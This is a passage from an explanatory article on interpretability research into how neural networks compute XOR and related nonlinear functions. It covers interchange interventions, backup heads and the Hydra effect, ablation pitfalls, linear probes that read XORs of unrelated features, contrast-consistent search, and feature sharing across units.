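$$p_t = p_{t-1} \oplus x_t,$$

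so every step is an XOR, and the network only has to remember one bit from one step to the next.

He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. In a recurrent network, the hidden activations after one bit feed into the next step. Each unit also has *gates*, extra weighted sums that control how much of its old activation it keeps, which makes it more complex than the units in the earlier XOR networks. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy on the 64 possible six-bit sequences.

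The researchers used interchange interventions to find out which units carry the parity. Suppose the network processes the bits 1, 1, 0 (parity 0) in a base run and 1, 0, 0 (parity 1) in a separate donor run. The researchers then build a mixed state, taking some units' activations from the donor and the rest from the base, and let the network continue with three more bits, such as 0, 1, 0 (parity 1). If the swapped units carry the parity, the final answer should be $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, as if the network had started with the donor's bits. Without the swap, it would be $0 \oplus 1 = 1$.

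The score of a set of units is the average probability that the output follows the donor, taken over all 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation. Base and donor have the same parity in half of the combinations, so swapping no units scores about 0.5. To score above 0.9, a set has to change the answer in more than 80% of the combinations where the parities differ.

He, Wu and colleagues computed this score for all 64 sets in every network. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest set that passed had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. No network stored its one bit of memory in a single unit that could control the answer by itself.

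These sets are sufficient in the sense that changing them changes the answer, but they may not be able to do the task alone. Suppose that six identical units each store the parity as +1 or −1, and the answer depends on the sign of their sum. Swapping three of them makes the sum zero, so an experimenter has to swap four to reverse the answer. Yet any one of the six would give the right sign if the other five were set to zero. Finding a smallest set of four units therefore doesn't show whether the network has six backups or four units that each store a different part of the information.

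The size of the smallest set can also change abruptly when the network barely changes. He, Wu and colleagues gradually moved one network's weights from one training checkpoint to the next. The score of the best three-unit set rose past the 0.9 threshold, so the smallest set shrank from four units to three. The network's accuracy was 100% both before and after the score crossed the threshold. Some of the differences among the 30 networks may likewise come from scores just above or below the threshold.

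### How many trials a claim needs

With six units and 512 combinations, researchers can calculate every score exactly. In larger networks they have to estimate scores from a sample of trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. The number of trials needed to establish that some set passes the threshold depends on how far the best set is above it. If $\tau$ is the threshold, $\Delta$ the gap and $\alpha$ the accepted risk of a false claim, the average number of trials is at least about

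$$\frac{2\tau(1-\tau)}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, as it does in opinion polls. The table shows this for the claim that three units are enough in one of the recurrent networks, with a threshold of 0.9 and a 5% risk of error. The last column gives the median for the test that He, Wu and colleagues designed.

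| Best set's gap to the threshold | Theoretical minimum | Trials their test needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Researchers who skip such a test and pick the best of many sets will often be wrong, because the set that looks best may just have been lucky. A six-unit network has 42 sets of up to three units, counting the empty one. In one configuration, the best of them was 1 percentage point below the threshold, so the claim that three units are enough was false. Yet at least one set appeared to pass 52% of the time with 100 trials per set, and 16% of the time with 1,000.

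### Six versions of GPT-2

He, Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small and on five models with nearly the same design, which a Stanford group had trained from different random starting weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The donor sentence repeated the other name, and the researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word. All six models were right at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass 0.9, while the other five needed two.

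This comparison is less clear evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. GPT-2 small differs from the other five models in its training and in a detail of how it calculates attention, so the third head may not be due to chance. The five models that differ only in their starting weights look rather similar. In each of them, exactly one pair of heads passes, combining a head from the ninth layer with one from the tenth or eleventh. The heads' numbers within their layers differ, but that numbering is arbitrary. At a threshold of 0.95, three of the five models still need two heads. The other two need three, but they had only just passed at 0.9 with two heads, scoring 0.907 and 0.905.

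### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The sentence-completion task has been a standard example in interpretability since 2022, when Wang and colleagues traced its circuit in GPT-2 small. *Name-mover heads* copy the correct name to the output, and *S-inhibition heads* steer them away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues also found backup name-mover heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

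He, Wu and colleagues tested subsets of 14 heads in GPT-2 small, including two of the usual name movers and five of the backups. The smallest set contains none of these seven heads and consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads. This may be because the name movers are redundant. If one is swapped, the others can still copy the old name, but swapping the S-inhibition heads can redirect all the name movers at once.

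McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. They studied a model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its *direct effect* was how much its output added to the score of the model's preferred next word. Its *total effect* was how much that score dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

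For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer added more to the score once an earlier one was gone. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off.

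The later multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also compensated, by lowering it less when the attention layer had not raised it.

In the small XOR networks, a backup copy's activation stays the same when the other copy is removed, whereas in the Hydra effect, removing one layer changes the activity of a later layer. Hidden units can't respond this way in a network with a single hidden layer and no recurrent connections, because none of them receives another's output.

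The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain this compensation. McGrath and colleagues call their first examples largely anecdotal. They also note that the compensation is partial, so removing a layer still reduces the score on average. They leave open whether the later layer replaces the information the missing layer would have supplied or only its effect on the score.

### Units built as logic gates

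It would be easier to see which units do what if each unit had an explicit logical form. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, another preprint, tests this by building the logic into the network. Two sigmoid functions of the input produce values $A$ and $B$ between 0 and 1, and a pair of hidden units then outputs

$$A \cdot B \quad\text{and}\quad A \cdot (1 - B),$$

which stand for "A and B" and "A but not B". If $A$ and $B$ are close to the two bits of XOR, the first output is the product term that linear functions lack.

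In networks made only of such layers, a single layer learned parity for up to eight bits, while a layer of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, learned it for up to six. Oskin counted parity as learned at 75% accuracy. The counting solution that Minsky and Papert described needs only one hidden unit per bit, although Oskin writes that networks which only add up their inputs need exponentially many threshold units for parity. A GELU layer could therefore in principle represent parity for more than six bits, and the comparison measures what each kind of layer learned from a fixed amount of training.

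A unit with two operands may use only one of them. If $B$ stays near 0.5 for every input, both outputs are about $A/2$, so the unit depends only on $A$. Oskin tracked the share of units that used both operands in 15 training runs on parity of seven, eight or nine bits. The share was 0.6% before accuracy suddenly jumped and 47.5% when it did. This timing suggests that the units using both operands solve the task, although removing them would be a more direct test.

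Oskin got a different result when he trained a 125-million-parameter language model on ordinary text, giving the logic-gate units a quarter of the parameters in each feed-forward layer. Fewer than ten units in the whole model met his strict criteria for using both operands, and nearly all of them were in the first layer. He also reports that two-operand logic faded during training, citing a fall in the first layer's average of $A \cdot B$ from 0.195 to 0.087. That average is a poor measure of logic. In every layer he lists, it is about half the average of $A$, since $B$ averages about 0.5. It may therefore have fallen only because $A$ was on less often.

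Oskin then removed individual units from the language model. In one unit, $A$ is on mainly for very common pieces of text, such as commas and "the", and $B$ separates these from content words such as "Nintendo". Silencing this unit or inverting its $B$ changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The picture changed when he removed the feature instead of the unit. The outputs of all the units in a layer add up to one long vector $v$, and many units can push it in the same direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, replacing $v$ with

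$$v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

cancels everything the units contribute along $d$. Removing the direction for common versus content words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a second feature, which marks sentence boundaries, the figure was 228.

Oskin concludes that the model spreads each feature over many units, so testing units one at a time understates the feature's importance. This is plausible, but a random direction is a weak control because the layer's output has 768 dimensions and may vary very little along most of them. A direction with as much variation as the feature but a different meaning would be a better control.

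The result also does not show that the units are backups in the strict sense. Each might contribute a small amount to a total that is larger than needed, as the ten weak copies do in the earlier XOR example.

Removing only the first layer's block of logic-gate units raised the loss by 2.23 nats. Removing the blocks from all layers raised it by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing each block separately add up to only about 3.5 nats. This would happen if units in different layers backed each other up. But removing equally many random GELU units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so much of the damage probably comes from the number of units removed.

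### A constant unit that looks important

The choice of replacement value can matter as much as the choice of units. Take the ReLU network for XOR, add a third hidden unit $h_3$ that always equals 1, and raise the output threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 to compensate. The network answers 1 when

$$h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 > 1.5.$$

The new unit has the same activation for every input, so it carries no information about $x_1$ or $x_2$. The table compares zero ablation with *resampling*, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. The last column gives the average number of cases the network gets right.

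| Unit | Cases right after zero ablation | Cases right after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2.75 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | 2.75 |
| $h_3$ | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes $h_3$ look as important as $h_1$ and more important than $h_2$. Resampling shows that the network only needs $h_3$ to keep its usual value, which a bias could supply.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found much the same thing in a language model. The preprint responds to a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons (hidden units in the multilayer perceptrons) from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not change the answer. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

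In Yavuz's first experiment, the language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. For each question, he selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt the answer and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. He measured the *margin*, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the alternative.

The selected neurons passed several common checks. Zeroing all 12 reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly and stayed similar when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24%.

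But when he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions, the margin stayed the same. Their activations were almost constant across questions. A typical neuron had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed by only about 0.12 from its average on the other questions. The same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, even after he swapped the two options. The group can therefore hardly supply the fact that the capital of France is Paris.

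The neurons may still do something useful. All the questions had the same format, so the neurons could, for instance, carry a constant signal that makes the model answer with a letter. Resampling among these questions would never reveal such a signal. Testing for it would require questions in other formats. The experiment does show that when zeroing a group of neurons has a larger effect than zeroing random ones, this is weak evidence that the group stores a particular fact.

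### Different neurons that change the same answer

Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model first has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. He calls Simba the *bridge*. He wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept those where it could answer both the full question and its two steps with a clear enough margin. This left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B, which all have between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

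This time he used patching with a chosen source. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the prompt's last token with those recorded when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He counted the answer as flipped when the model's score for the bridge exceeded its score for the correct answer. Patching the selected neurons flipped the answer for 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions in the three models, while patching 12 random neurons never did. When the models wrote out their answers, they began with the bridge for 9, 9 and 8 questions.

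Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that the full group was rarely needed to flip an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The table covers every question whose answer the full group flipped. Two subsets are *disjoint* if they share no neurons.

| Model | Smallest flipping subset: range | Smallest flipping subset: median | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
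|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1–6 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1–8 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1–7 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

Each model has its own set of questions, but the models rank in the same order on the seven questions they share. Of those seven, the three models have disjoint subsets for one, four and five questions.

Here, changing either of two disjoint subsets is enough to lose the original answer, as with the load-sharing copies in the XOR network. The subsets are closer to the opposite of backups, because if one backed up the other, the answer would survive when only one of them changed.

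Whether disjoint subsets exist depends heavily on how close the model was to changing its answer. A subset flips the answer if it reduces the margin by more than its original value, $m$. If the neurons' effects add up and none counteracts the others, two disjoint subsets can both flip the answer only if the full group reduces the margin by more than $2m$. The median effect of the full group was $1.5m$ in Qwen, $1.9m$ in Llama and $1.8m$ in Gemma, so many groups were near this limit. The joint effects were about a fifth smaller than the sums of the single effects, so two subsets could sometimes both flip the answer even when the full group's effect was below $2m$.

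Yavuz noticed that disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers mean little, but the arithmetic gives a reason to expect the trend. A group of neurons can therefore look unique on a question the model answers with high confidence and replaceable on one it answers with low confidence, even if the neurons work the same way in both cases.

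The neurons in this experiment were more specific to their question than those in the capital test. When Yavuz applied a group to a different two-step question and patched in that question's own first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%, depending on the model. But on rephrased versions of the original question, the subsets ranked in almost the same order as before.

Still, part of the effect comes from disrupting the neurons' usual activations. When he replaced them with activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba, the model's margin in favour of the correct answer fell by 85% to 92%. The matching first step then shifted the model's preference the rest of the way towards the bridge.

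These are pilot-scale results, with at most 11 questions per model and one random control group per question. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the scores alone and did not check whether the models would write the bridge. When he checked four small subsets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen, all four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

The selection of the 12 neurons also limits what the test can find. Six had the largest measured effects when changed alone, and the other six had the next largest estimated effects. Two neurons that back each other up might each have no effect when changed alone, so the selection could leave them out, and testing every subset of the 12 would then not reveal them.

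## XORs of unrelated features in language models

Yavuz started with neurons and measured their effect on an answer, whereas a researcher using a *linear probe* starts with a property, such as whether a sentence is true, and looks for it in a network's activations. The researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations $h$ of one layer, and trains a linear classifier, the probe, to predict the property from them. The probe predicts that the property is present when $w \cdot h + c > 0$. Training changes $w$ and $c$ but not the network. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, trains a separate probe for each position in a six-number sequence to recover the number there from a network's final state.

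A probe can successfully read a property that the network doesn't use. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that this risk grows with more complex probes and recommends interventions as a check. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares linear probes with small multilayer networks to test whether a model encodes a property linearly. For XOR, only the linear probe is informative, because a multilayer probe could compute the XOR itself. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done the nonlinear computation.

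Suppose a layer represents two features $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, along two directions:

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + \text{everything else}.$$

A linear probe can read "a and b" or "a or b", but it gets at most 75% accuracy on "a XOR b" when all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. If the layer has a third direction for the XOR, the four combinations lie at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any set of these corners from the rest, so the probe can read all 16 Boolean functions of $a$ and $b$.

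In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported that language models often have such a third direction even for unrelated features, although he had run his experiments to prove the opposite.

### The argument behind the experiments

The argument was about a method for finding out what a language model knows without giving the method any correct answers. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) turns each question into a *contrast pair*, with $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". It then trains a linear probe, followed by a sigmoid, to minimize

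$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few of a model's features other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no feature $g(q)$ of the questions. If the probe outputs $g(q)$ for $x^+$ and $1 - g(q)$ for $x^-$, both terms of the loss are zero. They also tested this on the language model Chinchilla-70B. Each contrast pair consisted of two prompts with the same film review, one calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both prompts in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the rest.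 Accuracy on the sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many of the 50 CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Marks didn't see how this was possible. A probe that detects "Banana" gives the same output for both members of a pair, so the first term is 1 instead of 0. Rohin Shah, one of the study's authors, replied that the probe detects "the label is negative" XOR "the prompt ends in Banana". This XOR has opposite values for the two members of a pair. CCS classifies a question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which cancels the label and leaves only "Banana".

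CCS also subtracts the average activation of the positive prompts from each positive prompt's activation, and does the same for the negative prompts. This stops the probe from simply reading the label, but it leaves the XOR in place because the XOR is 1 for half of the prompts in each group. Shah's explanation therefore works only if the model represents the XOR along a separate direction. He guessed that models often do this, but did not claim it for every pair of features. Marks thought the general claim was absurd and set out to refute it.

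### What the probes could read

Marks ran the language model LLaMA-2-13B on 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and another 1,500 that contained "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the others. The features were whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He trained the probes on layer 14's activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the data, and tested them on the rest.

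The probes for XORs were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate. "True" XOR "contains not" is a natural feature, since it shows whether the city is in the country named. But a probe could also read "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not", which has no obvious use. When a random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", a probe could read the XOR of those two word choices, which has no obvious use either.

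Marks also split the statements into those with and without "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from that group, much as CCS does with its pairs. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XORs involving it. This supports Shah's explanation of how the XOR survives the subtraction.

Other informal tests were less clear, and two of them hardly got beyond the 75% that a probe can reach without any XOR direction.

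| Model | Features | Accuracy on the XOR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | "Alice", "not" | nearly perfect |
| LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights | "Alice", "not" | no better than 75% |
| An unnamed internal model | "Alice", positive product review | up to 75%, against over 90% for each feature |
| Pythia-70M | not stated | above 75% only in the last layer at one training checkpoint |

The researcher who tested the internal model called the result preliminary. XOR directions are evidently common in at least one model, but these tests do not support the claim that every model has one for every pair of features.

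### How one unit makes XOR readable

A single ReLU unit that responds to both features is enough to let a probe read their XOR. If the layer still carries $a$ and $b$, and the unit adds $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ along another direction, the probe can combine the three with weights 1, 1 and −2, the output weights of the smallest XOR network. The model may use the unit for a different purpose. For example, a unit that recognises Michael Jordan from a first name and a surname computes an AND, which also makes the XOR of the two names readable.

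The unit doesn't have to compute an exact AND. Let $f(a, b)$ be its activation and define its *interaction* as

$$I = f(0,0) + f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1).$$

If $I$ isn't zero, a probe can compute XOR by giving the unit a weight of $-2/I$ and adjusting its weights for $a$ and $b$, much as the output unit does in the smallest sigmoid network. If $I$ is 0.02, the weight is −100, and the probe magnifies any noise in the unit a hundredfold. A probe can therefore read XOR almost everywhere in principle, but in practice the interaction must be large enough compared with the noise. Combining many units that each have a small interaction can improve the ratio of interaction to noise.

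Attention heads can also create interactions. A head has a limited amount of attention to distribute, so if it carries information about both $a$ and $b$, it may pass on less about $a$ when $b$ is present. The representation of $a$ then differs slightly depending on $b$.

### By-product or useful computation

Marks leaned towards the view that XOR directions are by-products. On this view, a model computes many features because they are useful, some of them correlate with "a and b", and a probe adds up these weak signals. He found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy for two arbitrary features, but thought the other explanations less likely.

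Probes on the shuffled LLaMA could detect "Alice" and "not" but couldn't detect their XOR, which shows that depth and size alone do not make XOR readable. In another informal experiment, someone passed random binary vectors through ten untrained ReLU layers, and XOR became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Copies probably help because each feature then makes up a larger share of every unit's input, so its interactions stand out more. Language models often carry the same feature in many places, though perhaps not in enough for this effect.

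Shah also considered whether models compute XORs because they are useful. With directions for $a$, $b$ and their XOR, later layers can read any Boolean function of the two features without another nonlinear step. Some XORs are also directly useful. Judging whether a "Yes" or "No" answer is correct takes an XOR (or XNOR) of the answer and the preceding statement's truth value, because "No" is correct exactly when the statement is false. Another suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations because it isn't yet determined which ones later layers will use. If so, training a model to be sparse should remove the XORs it never uses.

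Marks objected that the general claim makes the number of represented XORs grow exponentially. If a model represents the XOR of any two features it represents, then it also represents XORs of XORs. Three features give four XORs, and $N$ features give $2^N - N - 1$. A theorem by Forster implies that the activations need about $2^{N/2}$ dimensions for every XOR of $N$ features to be perfectly readable. A layer of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features.

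The strongest form of the claim is therefore false for any model that tracks more than a few dozen features. XORs of pairs need far fewer directions. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, so the features and their pairwise XORs would fit into 5,050 perpendicular directions. Shah expected XORs of larger groups to be weaker, because they are less useful and because chance interactions among many features are weaker.

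An interchange intervention along an XOR direction could help decide between the two explanations. If the model's answers never change as the XOR predicts, the direction is probably a by-product. There appears to be no published test of this kind for XORs of unrelated features, and Marks's probes cannot replace one.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's score back to features in earlier layers. For a toxicity probe, two features in the first layer carry most of the signal, and for a truth probe, the most informative features detect falsehood. Applying this method to an XOR probe might show whether the signal comes from one dedicated feature or from many weak interactions.

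### Why probes still generalize

XOR directions could make ordinary probes unreliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on data where $b$ is always 0. In these data, $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ are identical, so the probe will use both. The probe could then fail when $b$ is 1, because the two features become opposites.

The damage depends on how prominent the two directions are. If switching on $a$ moves the activations by $s$ units in one direction, and switching on the XOR moves them by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, then a probe with its boundary midway between the two training classes has weights $(s, 1)$ and a threshold of $(s^2 + 1)/2$.

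| $a$ | Score in training ($b = 0$) | Score in testing ($b = 1$) | Testing score if $s = 1$ | Testing score if $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $s^2 + 1$ | $s^2$ | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold | $(s^2 + 1)/2$ | $(s^2 + 1)/2$ | 1 | 2.5 |

If $s = 1$, the probe no longer separates the classes. If $s = 2$, it classifies every case correctly, but the scores are 1.5 from the threshold instead of 2.5, so it tolerates less noise. If the XOR is more prominent than the feature, the probe misclassifies every case.

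In Marks's data, the basic features were more prominent than their XOR. When directions were ranked by how much the activations varied along them, "contains not" lay along the first and "begins with Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it, perhaps because the XOR of truth and negation is useful to the model and therefore more prominent.

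XORs that are by-products should be faint because they rely on small interactions, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will mostly give them little weight. XORs that a model needs may be as prominent as any basic feature, and in that case a probe will generalize only if its training data include both values of $b$.

### Finding truth without labels

Unsupervised methods like CCS are more vulnerable, because subtracting the averages removes the prominent label direction but leaves its XORs with other features. Removing all of those XORs would also remove the truth feature CCS is meant to find, which is the XNOR of the label and the review's sentiment. For example, "The sentiment is positive" is true when the two agree.

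Knowing that an unwanted XOR is a by-product would also be of limited help. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, into the prompts, and the methods learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Whether an answer agrees with Alice is again an XNOR, and tracking it would probably be useful to a language model. A method that could discard every useless XOR would still need a way to distinguish the truth from Alice's opinion.

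Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, used Marks's finding to design a partial remedy. They average the activations of each contrast pair, group similar pairs into clusters, and subtract the averages within each cluster. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, the XOR of label and "Banana" has the same value for all the positive prompts in that cluster, so the subtraction removes the XOR.

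With random words added to the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77. Another unsupervised method, which uses the direction of greatest variation between the members of the pairs, improved from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with correct labels reached 0.94. The improvement is indirect evidence that the activations contain an interaction between the label and the random word, although Laurito and colleagues did not probe for the XOR.

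Clustering could remove the truth, although they argue that it cannot because averaging a pair cancels the difference between its true and false members. The average still reflects the review, so the clusters could separate positive from negative reviews. Every positive prompt in the cluster of positive reviews would then be true, and the subtraction would erase the truth just as it erases "Banana". The remedy therefore works only if the distraction affects the clusters more than the review's sentiment does.

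### Computing more features than there are units

Language models seem to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. They can do this through *superposition*, in which features have directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause small errors, which stay manageable as long as few features are active at once. *Computation in superposition* means that a layer also computes more features than it has units, so each unit has to contribute to many of them.

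Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on a task of this kind. The network received 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and had to output the AND of every pair. That makes 4,950 ANDs for a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. (The inputs arrived separately instead of in superposition, so Newgas calls this *compressed computation*.)

Training gave each unit only two different incoming weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, in no apparent pattern. So for any two inputs $a$ and $b$, the units form four groups. The table shows how each group responds if the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off.

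| $a$ | $b$ | A: 0.1 and 0.1 | B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: −0.25 and −0.25 | $4(A + C - B_1 - B_2)$ | $\tfrac{20}{3}(B_1 + B_2 - 2C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-last column is AND, which the network was trained to compute, and the last is XOR, which played no part in the training. Because the four response patterns are independent, a linear readout can produce any function of $a$ and $b$, including XOR. In this network, at least, the readable XOR is a by-product of computing AND.

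Newgas also uses this network to explain why probes still generalize. Reading XOR takes larger weights than reading $a$, so a penalty on large weights favours $a$. (His printed formula for the first input gives the second, but the weights have the same sizes.) If we spread each group's weight evenly over its units, the XOR probe's weight vector is about 3.5 times as long as the vector for $a$. Most of the difference comes from group C, which the XOR probe relies on heavily even though it contains only about one unit in 16.

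Every unit in this network contributes to every output, even when the hidden layer is large enough to give each AND its own unit. Averaging over many units reduces the noise that other active inputs add to each one. Searching for a small circuit that computes one particular AND would not reveal how the network works.

### Feature channels

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe a more selective way to share units. (This is a different Adler from the one who studied the modular neuron.) They assign each computed feature a *code*, which is a set of several neurons, and call the shared code a *feature channel*. In their hand-built example, the code for "$x_3$ and $x_6$" consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have a weight of 1 to these two neurons and 0 to all others. With a bias of −1, each of the two neurons computes

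$$\max(0,\; x_3 + x_6 - 1),$$

so both give the complete answer.

The repetition matters when codes overlap. Neuron 2 belongs to the codes for "$x_2$ and $x_4$" and for "$x_7$ and $x_9$". If $x_2$ and $x_7$ are on, this neuron receives 2 and turns on, although neither AND is true. The other neurons in the two codes stay off, because each receives only one active input. The next layer can detect the mistake by summing the neurons in each code. This redundancy works like the repetition in an error-correcting code, since the neurons in a code all turn on for their shared feature but turn on wrongly for different inputs.

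Adler and colleagues then trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to decide whether both inputs were on in at least one of eight pairs. The network learned codes that nobody had built in. The paired inputs $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Among the neurons that count in favour of "yes", $x_3$ overlapped with $x_4$, an input from a different pair, only in neurons 0 and 4.

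Suppose, for simplicity, that each active neuron adds 1 to the output and the threshold is 3.5. The correct pair scores 6 and the wrong one scores 2. The network can lose any two of the six neurons and still recognise the correct pair, but it fails if it loses three. One active neuron isn't enough to identify the correct pair, since even a wrong pair turns on two. These neurons are like the ten weak copies in the earlier XOR example, except that each is also used for other features. Neuron 4 is used for four of the eight pairs, so removing it would weaken all four.

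Some neurons count against a "yes" answer. They tend to have weights of opposite sign for the two members of a pair, so they turn on when one member is present without the other. Adler and colleagues describe them as essentially computing an XOR, but a neuron with weights 1 and −1 detects only "$x_3$ but not $x_{11}$". A full XOR also needs a neuron with the signs reversed, as in Bland's second strategy. These neurons cancel the false signal from wrong pairs, so an XOR-like signal can be useful even to a network whose task consists only of ANDs and ORs.

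The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough to give each pair its own neurons, yet the codes for different pairs overlapped. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping codes because far more of them exist than separate ones, but they have not proved it. Despite the overlap, they could recover nearly all the pairs from the weights of networks that had learned the task well, by matching each input with the one whose incoming weights were most similar in size.

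But sharing did not give unlimited capacity. In a harder task, the network had to detect whether any of several groups of four inputs was completely on. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, training errors began once there were as many groups as neurons. Newgas's network computed almost five ANDs per neuron, but only three of its inputs were ever on at once, and its answers were approximate.

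## Whether networks divide nonlinear tasks into modules

Adler and colleagues trained a network with enough neurons to handle each of its eight pairs separately, but the pairs shared neurons. A *modular* network would have a separate part for each subtask. Whether such parts appear depends on the task, the training and the activation function, and on whether a part must consist of whole units.

### Circuits that evolved to combine two XORs

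In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon studied this with simulated evolution. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs for two goals that contain the same pair of XORs:

$$(x \oplus y)\ \text{AND}\ (z \oplus w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x \oplus y)\ \text{OR}\ (z \oplus w).$$

In such a simulation, a program makes random changes to a population of circuits and keeps those that come closest to the goal. An engineer would build one block for $x \oplus y$, another for $z \oplus w$, and a final part that combines them. The two goals require different outputs when exactly one of the XORs is 1, which happens for 8 of the 16 inputs. A circuit that meets one goal perfectly therefore gets half of the inputs wrong when the goal changes, but a modular circuit can recover by changing only its final part.

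Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with a normalised version of a standard score. The score divides the gates into groups and compares the connections inside each group with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the total number of connections, $l_s$ the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ the number of connection ends at its gates. Two equally large groups with no connections between them score 0.5, and a division no better than chance scores about 0.

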